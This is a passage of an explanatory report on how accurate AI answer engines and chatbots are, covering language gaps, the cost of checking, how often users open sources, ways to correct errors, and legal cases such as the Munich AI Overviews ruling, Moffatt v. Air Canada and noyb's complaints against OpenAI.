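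The rates therefore don't contradict one another, and averaging them would be meaningless. The remaining differences in the last column can also be explained. The two tests at 20 per cent used assistants from the first half of 2025, and the medical one tried to provoke bad answers. Saturn's 5 per cent counts only invented or outdated rules and leaves out other errors, such as wrong sums, so its full rate of false statements must be higher.

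Which measure to use depends on what someone will do with the answer. The all-or-nothing standard is harsh but fair for a person filing a tax return, who needs every step, whereas settling a bet takes only the right name.

### Spanish and Hindi

An assistant can also serve some users much worse than its average accuracy suggests. In the election test, the models gave accurate and complete answers 71 per cent of the time in English but 55 per cent in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in their state, the models gave a full answer only 42 per cent of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English.

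Omissions caused nearly two thirds of the decline. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones and cited a similar mix of sources, but they more often left out an exception or a deadline. Literal translation also led some of them to confuse terms such as polling places and county election offices. In this case the models seem to have found the right pages but reported them less fully. The gap almost disappeared on the leading questions.

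The chatbots in the Stanford test did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3 per cent on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent on the other five services. The researchers believe the models read Hindi well but often can't find the Hindi article, so they answer from an English page on the same subject. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but the model answered 10 per cent, based on an English industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent.

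All the Stanford queries came from US servers, which may have favoured English pages. The BBC also restricts scraping, so some models may have had no access to the article behind the question. But that restriction applies to all six services, so it can't easily explain why Hindi did so much worse than Turkish or Arabic.

The EBU's results also varied widely, from 26 per cent of answers with a significant issue at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Each broadcaster had only about 120 answers and its own graders, so the EBU and BBC warn against treating the results as a ranking of languages. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, a difference that didn't depend on the graders' judgement.

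The two gaps need different remedies. Better indexing of Hindi news would help with the first premises of the argument for grounding, but it would do little for a Spanish-speaking voter whose assistant finds the official page and then leaves out the deadline.

### What searching and checking cost

The assistant could avoid many of these errors by searching more, reading more pages and checking its draft. But each step takes time and money, and a company with a billion users would pay for it billions of times.

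De la Fuente and colleagues recorded what developers charged through their APIs for each answer to an ordinary election question. The average ranged from 1.7 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5. At a billion answers a day, that would be between $17 million and $175 million daily. These prices cover the whole answer, not just the searching, and a company's own costs are presumably lower. But they show why a developer might hesitate to use its most thorough method for every question.

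Of the five models for which the team had prices, the most expensive was the most accurate and the cheapest was the least accurate. These prices don't support the team's conclusion that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance, because all the models, including GPT-5.5, were the ones people get for free. Saturn's comparison of free and paid models is better evidence for that conclusion.

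The more expensive models weren't more accurate on every type of question. On the leading questions, Grok was the second cheapest model and refuted every false claim, while Gemini was the second most expensive and did worst of the five. On the ordinary questions, neither response time nor the number of citations correlated significantly with accuracy. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show whether a given model would do better if it searched for longer.

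Checking a finished answer is harder at this scale. HallOumi needed about three minutes to check each overview on one consumer graphics card. If 13.7 per cent of 5 trillion searches a year show an overview, Google produces about 22,000 overviews a second, and checking them all this way would take nearly 4 million such cards running constantly. Google's own hardware would be faster, but any check would still add to the wait. GOV.UK Chat already takes over ten seconds per answer, which may be acceptable for a tax question but not for a web search.

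However, scale makes some checks cheaper. If 100,000 people ask what a passport costs, a $50 expert review costs a twentieth of a cent per person, and the assistant can reuse the checked answer until the official page changes. This works for common questions that have the same answer for everybody, but not for a question about someone's own pension, which nobody else will ask in the same form. Saturn's results suggest that assistants fail most on complicated questions of this kind.

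A developer therefore has to decide where to spend. The election results suggest an inexpensive rule that the assistant should search whenever the answer depends on a place or a date.

### How often people open the sources

Citations let users check some answers themselves, but Pew's tracking suggests that they seldom do. People clicked a link in Google's AI Overview in 1 per cent of the visits where an overview appeared. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits with an overview and 15 per cent of those without. Google calls Pew's method unrepresentative.

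People say they click through to sources much more often than Pew measured. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 per cent of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Faulty memory or a wish to seem careful may explain some of the difference. The surveys also ask about habits, while Pew counted every search, including the many that nobody would feel a need to check. Measured behaviour is still the better guide to how many errors users catch.

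In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42 per cent of chatbot users always or often click through to sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4 per cent of everyone surveyed. The two figures are consistent because only about 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42 per cent of 10 per cent is about 4 per cent. Among chatbot users who click through, 44 per cent say they want to verify facts.

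If people open cited pages as rarely for wrong overviews as for right ones, about 70,000 of 7 million wrong answers an hour would lead to a click on a source. Some of those readers would find the same error there. The answers themselves also give people little reason to check. The assistants in the EBU's test declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, and Saturn found that wrong answers sounded as authoritative as right ones. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

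Links therefore protect few of the people who receive a wrong answer, but they can help expose an error that many people see. If 100,000 people see the wrong passport fee and 1 per cent open the official page, 1,000 people will have the correct fee in front of them, and only one of them needs to report the mistake.

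## Correcting a wrong answer after release

Once somebody reports that the assistant gave the wrong passport fee, the company has to find out where the $80 came from, because the right fix depends on the cause. The company could fix the error in any of six places.

| Where the fix goes | How long it takes | Wordings of the question it covers | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source page | Minutes, once the publisher agrees | All that lead the assistant to that page | Very little |
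| The search index | Hours to days | All that used to bring up the bad page | Other questions that the page answered well |
| A block on the question | Minutes to hours | The listed phrases and perhaps close matches | Correct answers to the same questions |
| An expert-written answer | Days | Those close enough to the expert's question | Similar questions that need a different answer |
| An instruction to the model | Hours to days | Nearly all, in any language | Related answers, such as the child's fee |
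| The next model | Months | Possibly all | Facts that the old model had right |

The times are rough estimates, and they start only when the company accepts that the answer is wrong.

If the source page is wrong, correcting it is the best fix because every assistant that reads it benefits. But a blogger who abandoned a travel site years ago won't reply to emails, and there is nothing to correct on the page if the model misreported accurate information. If the passport office has updated its page but the index still holds last month's copy, fetching the page again is enough. Removing a blog from the index also removes its useful visa advice, and another blog with the same error may take its place.

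An instruction covers far more wordings of a question than a block does. The developer adds a line to the text the model receives before every conversation, such as "the adult passport fee is now $95", and the model can apply it however people phrase the question. But 10,000 corrections of 20 tokens each would give the model 200,000 tokens to process before every question. The developer can store the corrections and retrieve only the relevant ones, but then the fix depends on search again. Somebody also has to delete the line when the fee next changes, or the correction itself will be out of date.

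Waiting for the next model is slow and may not work, because its training data may still contain the old fee. Editing the current model's weights would be quicker, but these edits often fail in ordinary use. A sensible approach is to block the question within the hour, fix the source or the index, and then lift the block.

### The withdrawn liver test summaries

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* explains that people with liver disease could think their results were normal and delay treatment.

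Google then withdrew some of the summaries. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) lists two searches that no longer produced a summary, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed summaries only for specific phrases that the investigation had flagged.

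IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary. Google told The Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

Blocking by meaning instead of exact phrase would have caught more of these variants, but it would also have withheld more good summaries, such as one explaining what a liver test measures. Neither kind of block supplies the missing context, which is that normal ranges differ between patients and laboratories. Google would have to include that in the summary or show an expert's answer that explains it.

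### Asking again after a fact check

Outsiders can't change an assistant's index or instructions, but they can publish an accurate page and hope the assistant finds it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 on how well this works. Starting in February, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking and put them to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. They asked each question just before publishing their article and again once it was out.

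Over five months, 39 major errors were recorded, 33 before the relevant fact check was published and 6 after. Several models often made the same mistake, so there were 60 wrong answers before publication and 7 after. Most concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane window as real, then corrected themselves after the fact check appeared.

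Six of the seven later answers repeated an earlier mistake. Both Gemini 2.5 models still mistook an AI-generated image of Earth for a photograph from the Artemis II mission, although Grok had by then used the fact check to identify it correctly. In the seventh answer, Grok no longer attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but made a new mistake by denying that he was the mayor.

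The fall from 60 to 7 isn't a correction rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many claims it tested or whether it repeated every question. Some answers might have changed even without a fact check. Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that publishing them helped in those cases. Asking every question twice before publishing the fact checks would have shown how much the answers vary without them.

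Variation between answers to the same question also makes it hard to confirm a fix. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some were inconsistent or presented outdated information as current. Suppose an assistant still gives the wrong passport fee in one answer out of ten. Five checks will all return the correct fee 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and a tester needs 29 checks to bring the chance of missing the error below 5 per cent.

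OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface, not the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The second point matters because a model that can't open a post can't examine the picture, though it could then decline to identify it. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, so it can't show how the website would have answered before the fact checks appeared. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

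### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A false answer can harm someone who never used the assistant. A judgment by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, describes what happened when two publishing companies tried to get such an answer corrected.

On 20 January 2026, a search for one company's name and the German word for "scam", a query Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It accused the company of dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps run by other firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publishers. Asking the law firm to correct its page would not have helped, because the error wasn't in the page.

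The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, other versions had appeared, including one with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said the original text had disappeared because of an update through machine learning. Google had spent more than three weeks on the complaint without reaching a decision, far longer than blocking a phrase should take.

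On 28 May the court granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The parties mainly disputed whether Google was directly or only indirectly responsible. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine had to act on other people's pages only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews because they display third-party information.

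The court disagreed, because the overview used its own wording and structure and contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. Google could have discovered this by comparing the overview with those pages, without contacting the people who wrote them. The court also saw less reason to protect AI summaries from a duty to check, since people need search results to use the web but can manage without the summaries. And the publishers couldn't sue the websites for a claim the websites had never made. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists this gap in protection among the judgment's three main arguments.

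Google's lawyers also argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a publisher is liable for a misleading front page even if readers could find the truth inside, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew found that people clicked a link in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits, which suggests that the court was right about how people use overviews.

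Google had better arguments about some of the complaints against the publishers, for which it produced customer reviews describing unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court found that anonymous reviews didn't prove those accusations and contained no reliable evidence of subscription traps. It did reject two of the publishers' requests. One was to prohibit the claim that they worked with a debt collector, which they hadn't shown to be false.

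The court didn't accept that the problem was solved when the text disappeared, because the algorithm might generate it again. It also didn't tie the injunction to particular search terms, so Google has to prevent the false statements however people phrase the search. Because blocking a few phrases can't ensure that, Google would need to check each overview for the statements before showing it, or stop showing overviews about the publishers.

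The ruling doesn't settle whether Google is liable for a false overview that nobody has reported. The court thought a duty to check might begin only after a report, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not final and that Google planned to appeal. The company said it invested heavily in quality so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", which may well be true but does little to help a business that is the subject of an inaccurate one.

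A Berlin court answered a different question in its early June decision, which The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents as the opposite conclusion. The two courts do describe AI Overviews differently, but the Berlin case was about trademarks. *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026) explains that a perfume maker objected to summaries that compared its products with cheap imitations. The court found that Google wasn't using the perfume maker's trademarks in its own commercial communication. A company can avoid that kind of trademark use and still be responsible for a false accusation, so a higher court could uphold both decisions.

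### A company's own chatbot

A company can less easily blame other people's websites when its chatbot misstates the company's own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a case in which the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel.

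Air Canada refused the refund. It admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised to update the chatbot, but argued that Moffatt could have read the linked page. It also denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission".

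The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, reasonable care to be accurate and hadn't taken it, and he had reasonably relied on the answer. It saw no reason why he should trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, a trivial sum for an airline. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but both this tribunal and the Munich court rejected the argument that a link to an accurate page excuses a false answer.

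Moffatt could show exactly what the mistake cost him. Someone who gets the same false rule from a general assistant may find it harder to prove that its developer owed them the same care, because the developer doesn't sell the ticket.

### False information about a person

The Munich court didn't apply the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because the GDPR protects people and the publishers are companies. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have false data corrected. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has used both rules against OpenAI.

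The first complaint noyb filed about ChatGPT, with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or delete the date, saying that correction wasn't technically possible. OpenAI could block information in response to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but only by blocking everything about that person, so it couldn't remove the false birthday alone.

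In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, over a much worse error. A man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. OpenAI responded that it had since improved the version of ChatGPT in the complaint by adding web search, and that it was still researching ways to reduce such errors. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story when it searched the web for the man, but argued that the false data might remain in the model.

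It is legally unclear what counts as the data to correct. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. On that view, a filter or a search could be enough if it reliably stopped the false answer. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board took the more cautious position that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case.

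If the right to correction extends to the weights, developers have no dependable way to comply for one person at a time. They might also struggle to find what to correct, since a model can invent a birthday or a murder that was never in its training data. If the right covers only answers, developers still have to test the model with search switched off, because it might repeat the same story when asked about the man.
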